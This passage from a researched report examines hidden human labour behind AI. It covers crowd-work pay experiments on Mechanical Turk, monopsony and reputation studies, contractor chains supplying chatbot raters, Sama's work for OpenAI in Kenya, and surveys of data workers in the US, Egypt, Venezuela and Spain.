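Gray and Suri's prediction for 2055 is even weaker. They expected 60 per cent of today's global employment to become on-demand gig work by then, if online work kept growing at the same rate and current trends in temporary and contract staffing continued. Online work of this kind barely existed before the early 2000s, so its rapid early growth is a poor guide to the next several decades.

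Better figures are scarce partly because of secrecy. Otto Kässi, an economist who created an index of online jobs, told Prospect that crowd platforms were "super opaque" about their workforce. In 2016 Amazon banned the data scientist Panos Ipeirotis from Mechanical Turk after his tracking software showed a sharp fall in active requesters. He suspected that Amazon thought his conclusions were wrong. Definition is still a problem in later estimates. Bot Populi's *Platform power and the future of work* cites a World Bank estimate of up to 435 million online platform workers, but that covers far more than work disguised as automation.

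### Criticisms of "invisible" and "ghost"

According to Williams and Miceli, Raval asks how and for whom the work is invisible, and what happens when the workers are finally seen. *Ghost Work* shows why this matters through Rajee, an Indian worker who did Mechanical Turk tasks at night in Coimbatore. Her husband brought her tea if he was awake, and her family's recognition meant more to her than the money, but a requester saw only an ID. Asra tagged images for "Oscar Smith", the invented name that had concealed LinkedIn's business-card tasks, so she may not have known which company wanted the tags.

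Gray and Suri do say who cannot see the workers, including consumers, requesters and often other workers. But they sometimes write as if one remedy would work for all these groups. Telling Uber passengers about the identity check, for example, would not help Ayesha find other workers.

Newlands (2021), in *Lifting the curtain*, argues that companies reveal or conceal labour according to their commercial interests. She used existing literature and case studies to examine vendors that rent out AI over the internet. These vendors regularly hide the people who prepare data, check results or impersonate the software. But when customers have to help train a system for their own needs, the vendor must admit that the AI has limits and needs human effort. For example, someone selling a chatbot might promise automation at the first meeting and later ask the customer's staff to correct the chatbot's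 answers.

This complicates Gray's statement that companies sell contract labour as pure automation, because some buyers learn that the product needs people. However, they may learn only about the work they have to do themselves, and not about the vendor's paid workers. Newlands also worried that hiding work could harm its prestige, pay and recognition, according to BI Norwegian Business School (2022). She explains why a vendor would hide workers, but does not measure the effect on their wages.

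Others object that calling people ghosts makes them sound passive, as if they had no skills or plans. Much of *Ghost Work* contradicts that impression. Gowri, a 23-year-old in southern India, used Mechanical Turk to improve her English and typing, hoping to get a job in finance. Virginia, a project manager at Amara, was learning languages that she hoped to use in an international career. Gray and Suri insist that the work takes judgement, and the term properly describes how companies present the work, not the people who do it. But their guide also calls workers "latter-day ghosts in the machine", so it is understandable that readers apply the word to the people.

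### Ghostcrafting in Bangladesh

Rahman and Sultana coined the term "ghostcrafting AI" to emphasise the skill and improvisation of workers whom clients and platforms do not acknowledge. They did eight months of fieldwork between May 2024 and August 2025, mostly in Dhaka. They interviewed 34 people, 28 of them men, wrote short biographies of three and spent almost 60 hours watching classes at training centres.

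Abdullah, one of the three, had left a clothing shop where he earned about $100 a month. He had no computer, so he rented a desk at a training centre for his data entry, annotation and design work, and he worked part-time at a fuel station because his online income was too low. Other participants followed software tutorials in Chinese or Russian by copying what they saw on the screen. WhatsApp groups helped people solve problems, much like the networks in *Ghost Work*, but some workers also learned from their peers to bid unsustainably low.

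The participants' accounts complicate the claim that hiding workers lowers their pay. Twelve described racial discrimination in pay or communication, and one said that clients might offer a Bangladeshi $10 for a $50 job. Another used a friend's identity, bank details and remote computer to pose as an American, and said that hiding where he lived earned him far more than he could have made with a Bangladeshi profile. Nine participants said that clients had offered them extra money to remain anonymous, so for at least some clients, hiding workers raised costs instead of lowering them.

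But anonymity could reduce later earnings. Clients pressed six participants to sign non-disclosure agreements, and eight faced threats of legal action for showing finished work in their portfolios. A designer who accepts $20 to stay anonymous may lose more than that if the next client wants to see examples. Rahman and Sultana's interviews do not show how often this happened or how much it cost.

The study extends Gray and Suri's account to another country, but it covers a rather different group of workers. Only 15 of the 34 participants did data annotation, while many designed graphics or built websites, and most used freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr. Building a shop's website does not necessarily contribute to AI, so the study is better evidence about hidden online work in general than about AI's dependence on it. It also includes only the workers' side of each dispute.

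Rahman and Sultana propose confidentiality agreements that expire and contracts that would let workers show parts of finished projects. Clients with no real secrets to protect would lose little by agreeing, though some presumably want to pass the work off as their own.

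## Tests of whether hidden information lowers pay (2015 to 2023)

Gray and Suri argued that hiding workers keeps their pay down by preventing them from bargaining together and sparing companies public pressure. But they could not tell from their interviews how much hiding lowered pay, or separate its effect from that of competition between workers. Researchers, sometimes including Gray or Suri, have tested parts of the claim with experiments and platform records. Most of the experiments concern two other ways hiding could lower pay. Workers who cannot compare requesters may accept bad offers when better ones are available, and workers who cannot prove how good they are may earn a beginner's pay each time they change platform.

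### How a requester can pay less than the work is worth

A buyer of labour has monopsony power if it can pay workers less than their work is worth to it because few of them leave when pay falls. The word originally meant a market with only one buyer, but thousands of requesters can each have this power if workers do not readily move between them. Economists measure it by the labour supply elasticity, e, which is the percentage change in the work offered to a buyer when its pay changes by 1 per cent. A requester that cuts pay by 1 per cent loses about 5 per cent of the work offered to it if e is 5, but only about 0.1 per cent if e is 0.1.

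A requester who wants the largest possible gain will set its price as follows:

wage = value of the work × e ÷ (1 + e)

The formula reflects a trade-off. A higher price attracts more answers but reduces the requester's gain from each one, including those the requester would have received at a lower price. Suppose that each answer is worth $1.10 to a requester, that e is 0.1, and that a price of 10 cents attracts 1,000 answers.

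| Price per answer | Answers | Gain per answer | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 933 | $1.05 | $980 |
| 10 cents | 1,000 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
| 20 cents | 1,072 | $0.90 | $965 |

The requester does best by paying 10 cents, an eleventh of what the answer is worth. If e were 5, the requester would pay about 92 cents, because it would lose 97 per cent of its answers if it halved that price.

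The same arithmetic shows why bargaining together matters. If all the workers held out for 50 cents, the requester would still gain 60 cents per answer, and the higher price would attract 17 per cent more answers than before. Under monopsony, a minimum price can therefore raise pay without reducing work, as long as the work is worth more than the minimum to the requester. With a 50-cent minimum, a requester would no longer post a task worth only 30 cents to them.

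The formula is the same whatever keeps workers from leaving. They may not know that another requester pays better, or they may prefer certain tasks or have nowhere else to go. A low elasticity therefore shows that a requester could underpay workers, but it doesn't show that hidden information is the reason.

### What workers had to find out for themselves

Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015) argued in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* that Mechanical Turk's design gave requesters too much power over pay. They blamed the lack of information about requesters, and also the fixed prices, which prevented workers from negotiating and careful workers from charging more than careless ones.

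To learn how people found work, Kingsley and colleagues paid workers to mark their location on a map and say where they had heard about the task. The task ran for five weeks in spring 2014 and drew 4,856 responses, almost half from people who had found it through online forums. The researchers argued that nearly everyone would have used Amazon's search if it had provided enough information, and that the time workers spent on forums was a recruitment cost that requesters had passed on to them.

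The forum figure is decent evidence that workers relied on one another for tips, but it does not measure how much pay they lost through lack of information. The researchers acknowledge that workers also used forums for company and advice, and a quick map task is the kind of task people recommend to each other.

The researchers also found that a tenth of requesters posted nearly all the tasks on one day in August 2014. This probably understates how many requesters a worker could earn money from, because it counts tasks, not pay. One batch contained 39,588 tasks, and a one-cent task counted as much as a long survey. Kingsley and colleagues admitted they could not show that requesters paid less than the work was worth.

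### How little workers responded to price

Suri and three economists then estimated the elasticity at around 0.1 in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020). At that level, a requester could halve the pay it offered and lose only about 7 per cent of its workers.

Their first method used records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. They measured how long each batch took to disappear from the site, since workers who care about pay should finish well-paid batches sooner. In the raw data, better-paid batches tended to last longer, perhaps because the tasks were harder. The researchers therefore trained software to predict each batch's price and duration from its description, size, time limit and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted, but only slightly. An extra 10 per cent in pay went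 with about 0.8 per cent less time.

The software may have missed something that made certain tasks attractive, so the researchers also reanalysed five experiments in which other teams, or some of the same researchers, had varied pay at random. Three of these began with a simple task that asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future work. The experimenters divided those who said yes into groups and offered every group the same new task at a different price. Workers could see only their own group's offer. The 2018 working paper by Dube and colleagues gives the results for two of these experiments in full:

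| Task | Pay | Workers offered it | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a product review was positive | 3 cents | 600 | 59.5% |
| | 4 cents | 600 | 58.5% |
| | 5 cents | 600 | 61.8% |
| Thinking of uses for a brick | Nothing | 131 | 51.9% |
| | 5 cents | 89 | 58.4% |
| | 25 cents | 118 | 69.5% |

More than half the workers were willing to think of uses for a brick without pay. Across the three experiments, the elasticity was 0.06. In the other two, experimenters offered workers extra work after they had finished a first task, and these workers responded somewhat more to pay. The weighted average elasticity for all five experiments was 0.14.

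The working paper calculates from these estimates that workers received less than 20 per cent of the value of their work if requesters fully used their power. The simple formula gives 9 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1. The working paper's figure is higher because it also accounts for the effect of pay on whether workers continue once they have started.

There are good reasons not to apply this figure to the whole market. The difference between three and four cents is hardly worth thinking about, and the people in these experiments had already said they wanted more work. The offers were also isolated, whereas a requester who reliably paid more for thousands of tasks might become known on the forums and attract far more workers over several months. The model in the appendix to Dube and colleagues' published article omits this effect because it assumes that workers consider only the offer in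 front of them.

The experiments also measured how much work people would do for one requester, not across the whole platform. If every requester doubled its pay, more people might join Mechanical Turk and existing workers might stay longer. One of the five experiments was meant to measure this wider response, but Dube and colleagues point out that its design could capture only the response to a single requester.

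The assumption that requesters used all their power is doubtful too. In Hara and colleagues' data, hourly pay varied so widely between requesters that some evidently paid more than they had to.

The choice of method may also have made requesters look more powerful. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, compared 1,320 elasticity estimates from 53 studies. Studies that directly measured how workers responded to pay, as Dube and colleagues did, found lower elasticities than studies that inferred this response from how pay varied with the number of workers. The gap remained after Sokolova and Sorensen controlled for 22 other differences between the estimates.

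The bigger difficulty for the claim that hiding lowers pay is that the elasticity does not explain why workers responded so little. Dube and colleagues suggest that workers may have had strong preferences among tasks, or may have struggled to tell which task was best because they could not sort the list by hourly pay. In the researchers' model, both explanations can produce the same pattern of choices, so even perfect data on prices and acceptances could not separate them. They also note that an earlier study of American nurses had found similarly low elasticities. Hospitals and their nurses know each other's identities, so an employer can have this much power over pay without hiding anyone.

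### Thirty-six invented employers

To test whether information matters, researchers have to change what workers know while keeping pay the same. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, did this by creating 36 requester accounts on Mechanical Turk. On Turkopticon, the site where workers rated requesters, they posted good reviews for 12 of the accounts, bad reviews for another 12, and none for the remaining 12. Each reviewed account received 8 to 12 reviews, based on real reviews of other requesters.

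The accounts took turns posting work for an hour at a time over three days, on a schedule that gave all three kinds of account equal shares of each part of the day. Every account paid 20 cents for the same task, which was to find the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt and enter their names, quantities and prices. On the third afternoon a worker noticed the similar names and suspicious reviews, and posted a list of the accounts on Reddit. The researchers then revealed the experiment and promised that everyone would be paid. Their preferred analysis leaves out the last 12 hours.

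In the remaining 60 hours, requesters with good reviews received completed work 84 per cent faster than those with bad reviews, and requesters with no reviews received it 36 per cent faster than those with bad ones. The quality of the work was about the same. The effect would probably have been larger if all workers had seen the reviews, since only 55 of 100 workers in a separate survey mentioned using Turkopticon.

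Workers therefore cared much more about a requester's record than the pay experiments suggest they cared about price. Benson and colleagues used an elasticity from Horton and Chilton's earlier research to estimate that a requester with bad reviews would have to offer 59 cents to recruit as fast as a well-reviewed one offering 20 cents. With the lower elasticity of 0.06, the same rough calculation gives about $3. Neither figure is reliable, because both are so far from the prices tested. But it makes sense that reviews would matter more to workers, because a higher price is worth little if the task takes an hour or the requester rejects the answer.

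Every account offered 20 cents, so the experiment does not show that reviews raised pay. A requester with a good reputation could even use it to recruit workers for less pay. To find out what the reviews were worth to workers, the researchers audited real requesters. One research assistant chose tasks from requesters with good, bad or no reviews. A second did the tasks as carefully as possible, without knowing which kind of requester had posted them.

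| | Good reviews | No reviews | Bad reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advertised price | 28 cents | 16 cents | 28 cents |
| Share of tasks rejected | 1.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% |
| Days until a decision | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Actual pay per hour | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Workers could not tell well-reviewed requesters from badly reviewed ones by the advertised price, but the well-reviewed ones paid about 40 per cent more per hour. Around 80 per cent of the difference arose because the badly reviewed requesters' tasks took longer, and the rest because those requesters rejected more work. Without the reviews, workers had no easy way to tell which 28-cent task would take twice as long. These results are the best evidence that hiding information about requesters cost workers money.

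However, the 40 per cent that one worker could gain by choosing better requesters does not show how much all workers would gain if Amazon had published the same information. Good requesters had a limited number of tasks, so informed workers may have taken those tasks from uninformed ones. Average pay would rise only if bad requesters had to improve their terms or lost business to better ones.

Benson and colleagues' theory includes a way in which this could happen. An honest requester keeps the difference between what the work is worth, y, and the wage, w. A dishonest one can keep all of y by rejecting the work, but loses future workers who hear about it. Honesty pays only if

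w ≤ y × [1 − (1 − d) ÷ k]

where k is the share of workers who know the requester's record and d is how much the requester values next period's profits compared with today's. If the work is worth $1 and d is 0.9, an honest requester can afford to pay up to 50 cents when 20 per cent of workers know its record, and up to 80 cents when half of them do. These are the highest wages at which honesty still pays. Nothing in the formula makes a requester pay that much, and one with monopsony power might pay far less.

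The researchers also compared how much work each requester got done before, during and after seven Turkopticon outages, which lasted about ten and a half hours on average. Well-reviewed requesters who seldom posted tasks lost workers during the outages, while well-reviewed requesters whom workers already knew gained them. The outages hardly affected badly reviewed requesters, presumably because their workers did not use Turkopticon. So public reviews helped small, honest requesters compete. The data recorded only advertised pay, so it is unknown whether workers earned less per hour during the outages.

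### Giving newcomers a record

Workers are also at a disadvantage when they cannot show their skills, for example when they join a new platform and cannot transfer their approval rating.

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, a draft of an article published the following year, Pallais (2013) tested how much a public record of past work is worth. She advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours on oDesk, a freelance marketplace where workers had profiles and proposed their own hourly rates. Of the 3,767 people who applied at $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and published a rating of each one's work. Half of those hired could also receive a detailed comment on their speed, accuracy and punctuality if they scored at least four out of five.

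Among people who had never worked on oDesk, the share who found another job in the next two months rose from 12 to 30 per cent. Their average earnings rose from about $10 to $27, and they raised their advertised rates by about a tenth. An ordinary rating did not help people who already had a record, but the chance of a detailed comment raised their average earnings from $101 to $187. The newcomers' prospects improved only after Pallais published the ratings, not when employers could see just that someone had hired them. This suggests that the information in the ratings helped them more than the work experience or the fact of having been hired.

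However, detailed comments reduced the earnings of workers who had performed poorly. Average wages also fell in the types of work where Pallais had hired the most people, relative to other types, although employment rose. Employers had more workers with proven records to choose from, so workers faced more competition. Publishing records can therefore help the workers who receive them while lowering average wages.

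Freelancing also differs from microtask work in how a good record affects pay. Freelancers with good records can charge more, whereas a Mechanical Turk worker with a perfect approval rating gained access to more tasks but still had to accept the requester's price. Pallais's experiment shows the value of a record but doesn't show what would happen if workers could take it to another platform, because she published the ratings on the platform where workers had earned them.

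### When openness lowers pay

Telling workers what others earn can also lower their pay. Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen (2019), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market*, studied online markets for low-skilled temporary jobs, some of which made pay more visible than others. Pay was more equal but lower where workers could see it. In a field experiment, pay transparency raised employers' profits by 27 per cent.

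The reason is that paying one worker more becomes expensive once the others hear about it. Suppose an employer pays ten workers $12 an hour, and each hour of work is worth $20. An eleventh person asks for $18. If pay is secret, the employer can agree and still make $2 an hour. If the other ten will find out and demand the same, agreeing costs an extra $60 an hour, so the employer refuses. Applicants expect this and ask for less.

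The two economists later found the same pattern in ordinary jobs, as they describe in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* in Microeconomic Insights. Between 2004 and 2016, thirteen American states passed laws protecting workers' right to discuss their pay. Over the next three years, these laws reduced average full-time wages by about 2 per cent. Wages fell by about 4 per cent for workers with college degrees, who tend to negotiate individually, and hardly at all in unionised occupations.

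This is a valid objection to the idea that visibility always raises pay, but it applies poorly to Mechanical Turk. In the economists' model, complete openness about pay within a firm has the same result as the employer announcing one fixed wage for everyone. Requesters on Mechanical Turk already did that, so workers had no secret deals to lose. They lacked a way to compare hourly pay and rejection rates between requesters. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson think openness across employers could raise wages, because workers could move to employers who pay more, and employers would have to compete for them.

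On freelance platforms, workers may even benefit when buyers have trouble comparing them. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, found that workers on platforms for short remote jobs kept a substantial share of the gains, even though job seekers far outnumbered jobs. Buyers could not easily search through all the candidates, and the candidates were not interchangeable, so those whom buyers did consider could charge more than the minimum they would accept. Making every worker easier to find might increase competition and reduce that advantage.

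Stanton and Thomas also estimate that applying traditional employment rules to these platforms would reduce hiring and leave workers as a group worse off. Workers on these platforms have the power to charge more than the least they would accept, so a rule that raises the cost of hiring can put buyers off. The case for a minimum price on Mechanical Turk is different because requesters hold the power there, and those who pay far less than the work is worth can afford to pay more.

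None of these experiments tested whether public pressure raises pay, because none revealed the workers to the customers who used the finished product. None let crowd workers bargain together either. Pay was not cut in unionised occupations, which shows that collective bargaining can protect workers from one effect of openness, but not that crowd workers scattered across many countries could hold out for higher pay.

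### Other reasons for low pay

Even if requesters had hidden nothing, many people would still have been competing for the same tasks. The monopsony formula does not include the number of workers, because it is for a requester that wants as many answers as it can profitably buy. But a requester that needs only 10,000 labels can lower the price it offers until just enough people accept, and the more workers there are, the lower that price is.

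Pay also depends on what workers could earn at home. Agrawal, Horton and colleagues, in *Digitization and the Contract Labor Market*, describe online contract work as mostly long-distance trade between richer and poorer countries. On oDesk in 2010, about 80 per cent of employers but only 37 per cent of workers were in the United States. In Toxtli and colleagues' sample of Mechanical Turk workers, Americans earned perhaps twice as much per hour as Indians. The site showed requesters little about either group, so hiding the workers is unlikely to explain most of that difference. Location, access to tasks and what people could earn elsewhere are more plausible reasons.

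Buyers do not simply hire whoever is cheapest, so low local wages are not a full explanation. *Are Online Work Platforms Creating a Frictionless Global Labor Market?* (2016) used 44 months of transactions on Nubelo, a Spanish-language freelance platform, to test whether cost differences were moving jobs to low-wage countries. The results suggested that the information problems of traditional labour markets were worse online. Agrawal and colleagues likewise argue that seemingly small gaps in information have significant effects on these platforms.

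Of these causes of low pay, easily replaced skills are the hardest to separate from the hiding of workers. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph contains a dog, and such work would probably pay little even if everyone knew who did it. But some workers are much faster or more accurate than others, and a requester who sees only an ID and an approval rating may not be able to tell which ones. Pallais's results suggest that some workers who seem low-skilled have skills that nobody has recorded.

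Benson and colleagues' audit gives a rough idea of how much of the shortfall in pay came from workers not knowing about requesters. Well-reviewed requesters paid $2.83 an hour, 40 per cent more than the $1.99 paid by badly reviewed ones. The global supply of workers cannot easily explain this difference, because both groups used the same platform and could draw on the same workers. But a worker who knew which requesters to avoid, and switched from badly reviewed to well-reviewed ones, would have closed only about a sixth of the gap between $1.99 and the American minimum wage of $7.25. The share might have been larger if better information had forced every requester to compete, or smaller if the good tasks had run out.

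## Contractor chains behind chatbots (2021 to 2026)

Mechanical Turk was a single platform between the buyer and the worker, but companies that build chatbots often use several intermediaries. An AI developer hires a vendor, the vendor may bring in a staffing agency or a crowd platform, and the last firm in the chain pays the worker. Early critics of crowd work worried mostly that workers were invisible to buyers. In these chains, the worker often does not know who the buyer is, or does not know how much the buyer is paying.

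### Why chatbots led to longer chains

A chatbot first learns from a large amount of text, and people then teach it which answers are good. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot produces several answers to a question and a worker rates them. The developer trains software to predict these ratings, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the software predicts will score well. Workers also write model answers for the chatbot to imitate, and try to provoke it into giving harmful answers so that the developer can train it not to.

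Rating chatbot answers is harder to run as a five-cent microtask than drawing boxes around pedestrians, because raters have to learn long guidelines, apply them consistently and sometimes read private or disturbing material. That probably gives developers a reason to want supervised workers, and they can pay a vendor to supply them instead of employing them.

Google's arrangement has up to four layers. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, employs about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google, according to The Nation. Other raters on the same projects work for one of at least seven staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. A rater may therefore evaluate Google's AI under GlobalLogic's rules but be paid by a staffing firm such as Digitive or Cynet.

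Microsoft's chain runs through UHRS, the crowd platform that Gray and Suri studied. Workers reach it through vendors such as Clickworker. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), an Egyptian worker describes how the pay arrives. The money goes from UHRS to Clickworker, which holds it for 39 days, then to PayPal, and reaches the worker's card at the start of the following month.

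In March 2026, Margarida Silva of SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, published a map of these suppliers in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. She identified 30 intermediaries working for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon used 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft used 15 each. Silva relied on public sources, so the true number is probably higher. Content moderation also relies on contractors. According to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), 17 major firms run it in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients.

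### What each layer hides

Users may not know that the chain exists. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI, under that code name, was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and rate and criticise several possible replies. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI told Cox that it filters conversations to remove personal information, and it acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes.

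This secrecy harms users at least as much as workers. It can hurt workers later, because their next employer learns nothing from a code name on a CV. Many data workers also sign non-disclosure agreements, and a Digitive rater told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that being unable to give details "hurts resumes". Freelancers in Bangladesh had the same trouble when clients would not let them show finished work.

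Vendors often recruit under other names. Scale AI has used the name Remotasks, Labelbox runs a platform called Alignerr, and the Canadian company Telus operated in Barcelona as CCC Barcelona Digital Services. These names make a firm's record harder to check, as the name "Oscar Smith" did on Mechanical Turk.

Developers tend not to name their vendors. Silva reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. After TIME magazine published an article in February 2022 about Sama's treatment of Facebook moderators, a Lufthansa subsidiary had Sama remove evidence of their business relationship from its website.

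Crowd workers are the least likely to know who is buying their work. One who used Mechanical Turk and other platforms told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had labelled satellite images and wondered what the images were for. Raters further up the chain often know the client. GlobalLogic's raters know that they work on Google's products, and Sama's staff in Kenya could send questions to OpenAI's researchers. But they may not know the price the client pays, and without it they can't tell whether the vendor could afford to pay them more. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want vendors to disclose the difference between that price and the wage.

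### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Many of the passages described sexual abuse, violence or hate speech. About three dozen people in Kenya labelled them, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that it later built into ChatGPT. Unlike crowd workers, the labellers were employees with nine-hour shifts, a monthly salary and managers who knew them.

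*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers. The contracts priced each hour of work at $12.50.

| | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, minimum | $1.32 | 11% |
| Junior labeller who exceeded every target | $1.44 | 12% |
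| Quality analyst who met every target | $2.00 | 16% |
| Lowest pay, according to Sama | $1.46 | 12% |
| Highest pay, according to Sama | $3.74 | 30% |

Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. Three employees said managers expected them to read 150 to 250 passages per shift, but Sama said the number was 70.

The gap between $12.50 and the wage had to cover costs as well as profit. Sama said the price covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. If every five junior labellers on $1.44 needed one analyst on $2 and one team leader on $3.74, and OpenAI paid only for the junior labellers' hours, take-home pay for all seven people would come to about $2.59 for each hour billed. Almost $10 would remain for taxes, benefits, offices, counselling, other managers, sales and profit. The staffing ratio is invented, but the wages of analysts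 and team leaders alone could not account for most of the gap. Nobody outside Sama knows how much of the remainder was profit.

Higher pay would have cost OpenAI little. The company said the contracts ended up being worth about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Doubling a $1.44 hourly wage for those hours would have added roughly $17,000, before tax. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly discussing an investment that would value it at $29 billion.

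OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. All four employees said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty. The contract allowed OpenAI to say it had believed conditions were better, although nothing stopped it from checking. This gives some support to the claim that hiding workers makes poor treatment easier to defend.

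Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early. Sama said it did so because OpenAI had asked for some illegal images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. The four employees said managers had told them the reason was TIME's article about the Facebook moderators. Three days after that article appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the company would wind down that work.

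Most of the labellers moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 that Sama paid for explicit material, and some lost their jobs. Junior labellers earned a basic salary of $170 a month, so losing the bonus cut their usual pay by 29 per cent. One employee told Perrigo that the work had been "a way to provide for our families". If the article did cause the cancellation, it ended some harmful work but left the workers poorer. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) described Kenyan workers as still underpaid for training AI in March 2026.

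### What American data workers reported

Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Twenty-three per cent had health insurance from their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance such as food aid.

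The groups that ran the survey had an interest in its results. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) published the report in September 2025 while it was organising some of these workers. TechEquity and AWU-CWA wrote in the invitation, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the findings would support efforts "to build worker power". The groups recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which people with complaints are more likely to follow. The survey is good evidence of what can happen in an American contractor chain, but its percentages may not hold for data workers in general.

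As on Mechanical Turk, unpaid time lowered workers' effective hourly pay. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. For someone with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce effective pay from $15 an hour to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. More than half also took unpaid qualification tests, which did not always lead to work.

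Some vendors pay workers for a task's estimated time, even when the task takes longer. A Telus worker gave the example of being paid for five minutes to review a video that takes ten, which cuts a rate of $14 an hour to $7, slightly below the federal minimum wage. A Digitive worker recalled a manager warning raters to work faster or lose their jobs, because their firm had not yet won the project.

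Independent contractors, who have the fewest legal protections, reported a median of $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. But only about 20 contractors gave a wage, and contractors must cover their own insurance, holidays and a larger share of payroll tax. More than half of contractors also trained without pay, compared with a tenth of full-time employees.

### Egypt, Venezuela and Spain

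Raymond and colleagues surveyed Egyptian crowd workers in 2024 by posting paid tasks on Microworkers and Clickworker, and received 639 complete responses. They also held ten focus groups, mostly in 2025, where they asked other workers about pay and professional identity. The researchers belong to DiPLab, an academic research group on platform labour, which published the report. They acknowledge financial support but do not name the funders.

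The respondents averaged $58.76 a month from platforms. The researchers note that this is less than half the Egyptian minimum wage of about $147 a month, but the comparison is misleading because the respondents spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms and many had other jobs. They earned $1.22 an hour, more than the Egyptian average of $1.01. At the monthly hours implied by that average, the minimum wage is about 76 cents an hour.

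Still, three-quarters of the workers depended on platforms to pay their bills, and nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month, so a few high earners must have raised the average. Collecting their earnings also cost money. One worker had to buy a payment card because local banks no longer dealt with PayPal, and 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to bring their earnings into Egypt.

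Lack of other work matters even more in the research of Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale University. His book *Platform Extractivism*, which the University of California Press published in October 2026, follows Venezuelans who turned to data work during their country's economic collapse and the pandemic. The book began as doctoral research, funded for fieldwork in Latin America. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that he chose Venezuela after a colleague noticed surprisingly heavy web traffic from there to data-work platforms. The pandemic then forced him to do the research remotely, which probably excluded people without a reliable internet connection, though data work excludes them too.

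Posada argues that platforms profit from economic crisis. If he is right, Venezuelans accepted low pay mainly because they had lost better options, and they might have accepted it even from a client whose name and prices they knew. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report by the German development agency GIZ, likewise places much of this work where jobs are scarce and youth unemployment is high, and describes the workforce as hidden and undervalued. Because workers in these countries are both hidden and short of alternatives, it is hard to tell how much each condition lowers their pay.

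The evidence from Spain comes from *This is Capitalism* (Luciana, 2026), in which a data annotator at an international outsourcing firm that serves Apple combines her own experience with interviews of colleagues. She describes monotonous work, impossible targets and wages that depend on which language market a person serves, a practice she considers illegal. She also writes that Apple plays its vendors off against each other for lower prices. Her piece belongs to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which workers investigate their own workplaces. Its founders list the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Weizenbaum Institute among its funders (Miceli and Dinika, *Data Workers' Inquiry*). Luciana is an insider and an activist, and her summary doesn't include Apple's side, so her account of how Apple negotiates needs support from contracts or from the vendors.

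### Unequal terms for the same work

GlobalLogic's raters offer the cleanest pay comparison because they did similar work in the same country for the same client, but through different employers. The Nation (2025) reported that raters hired through staffing agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their coworkers after the agencies took their share. Agency workers classed as temporary got no paid holidays, and those classed as contractors got no paid time off at all, including sick leave.

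The extra layer evidently cost these workers money, but not necessarily because it hid them. An agency has to cover its costs and make a profit even if everyone knows its name. GlobalLogic's managers could also see the raters' work, and the raters knew that colleagues had better terms. The layers may make it harder for raters to demand equal terms, since the agency can point to its contract with GlobalLogic, and GlobalLogic to its contract with Google.

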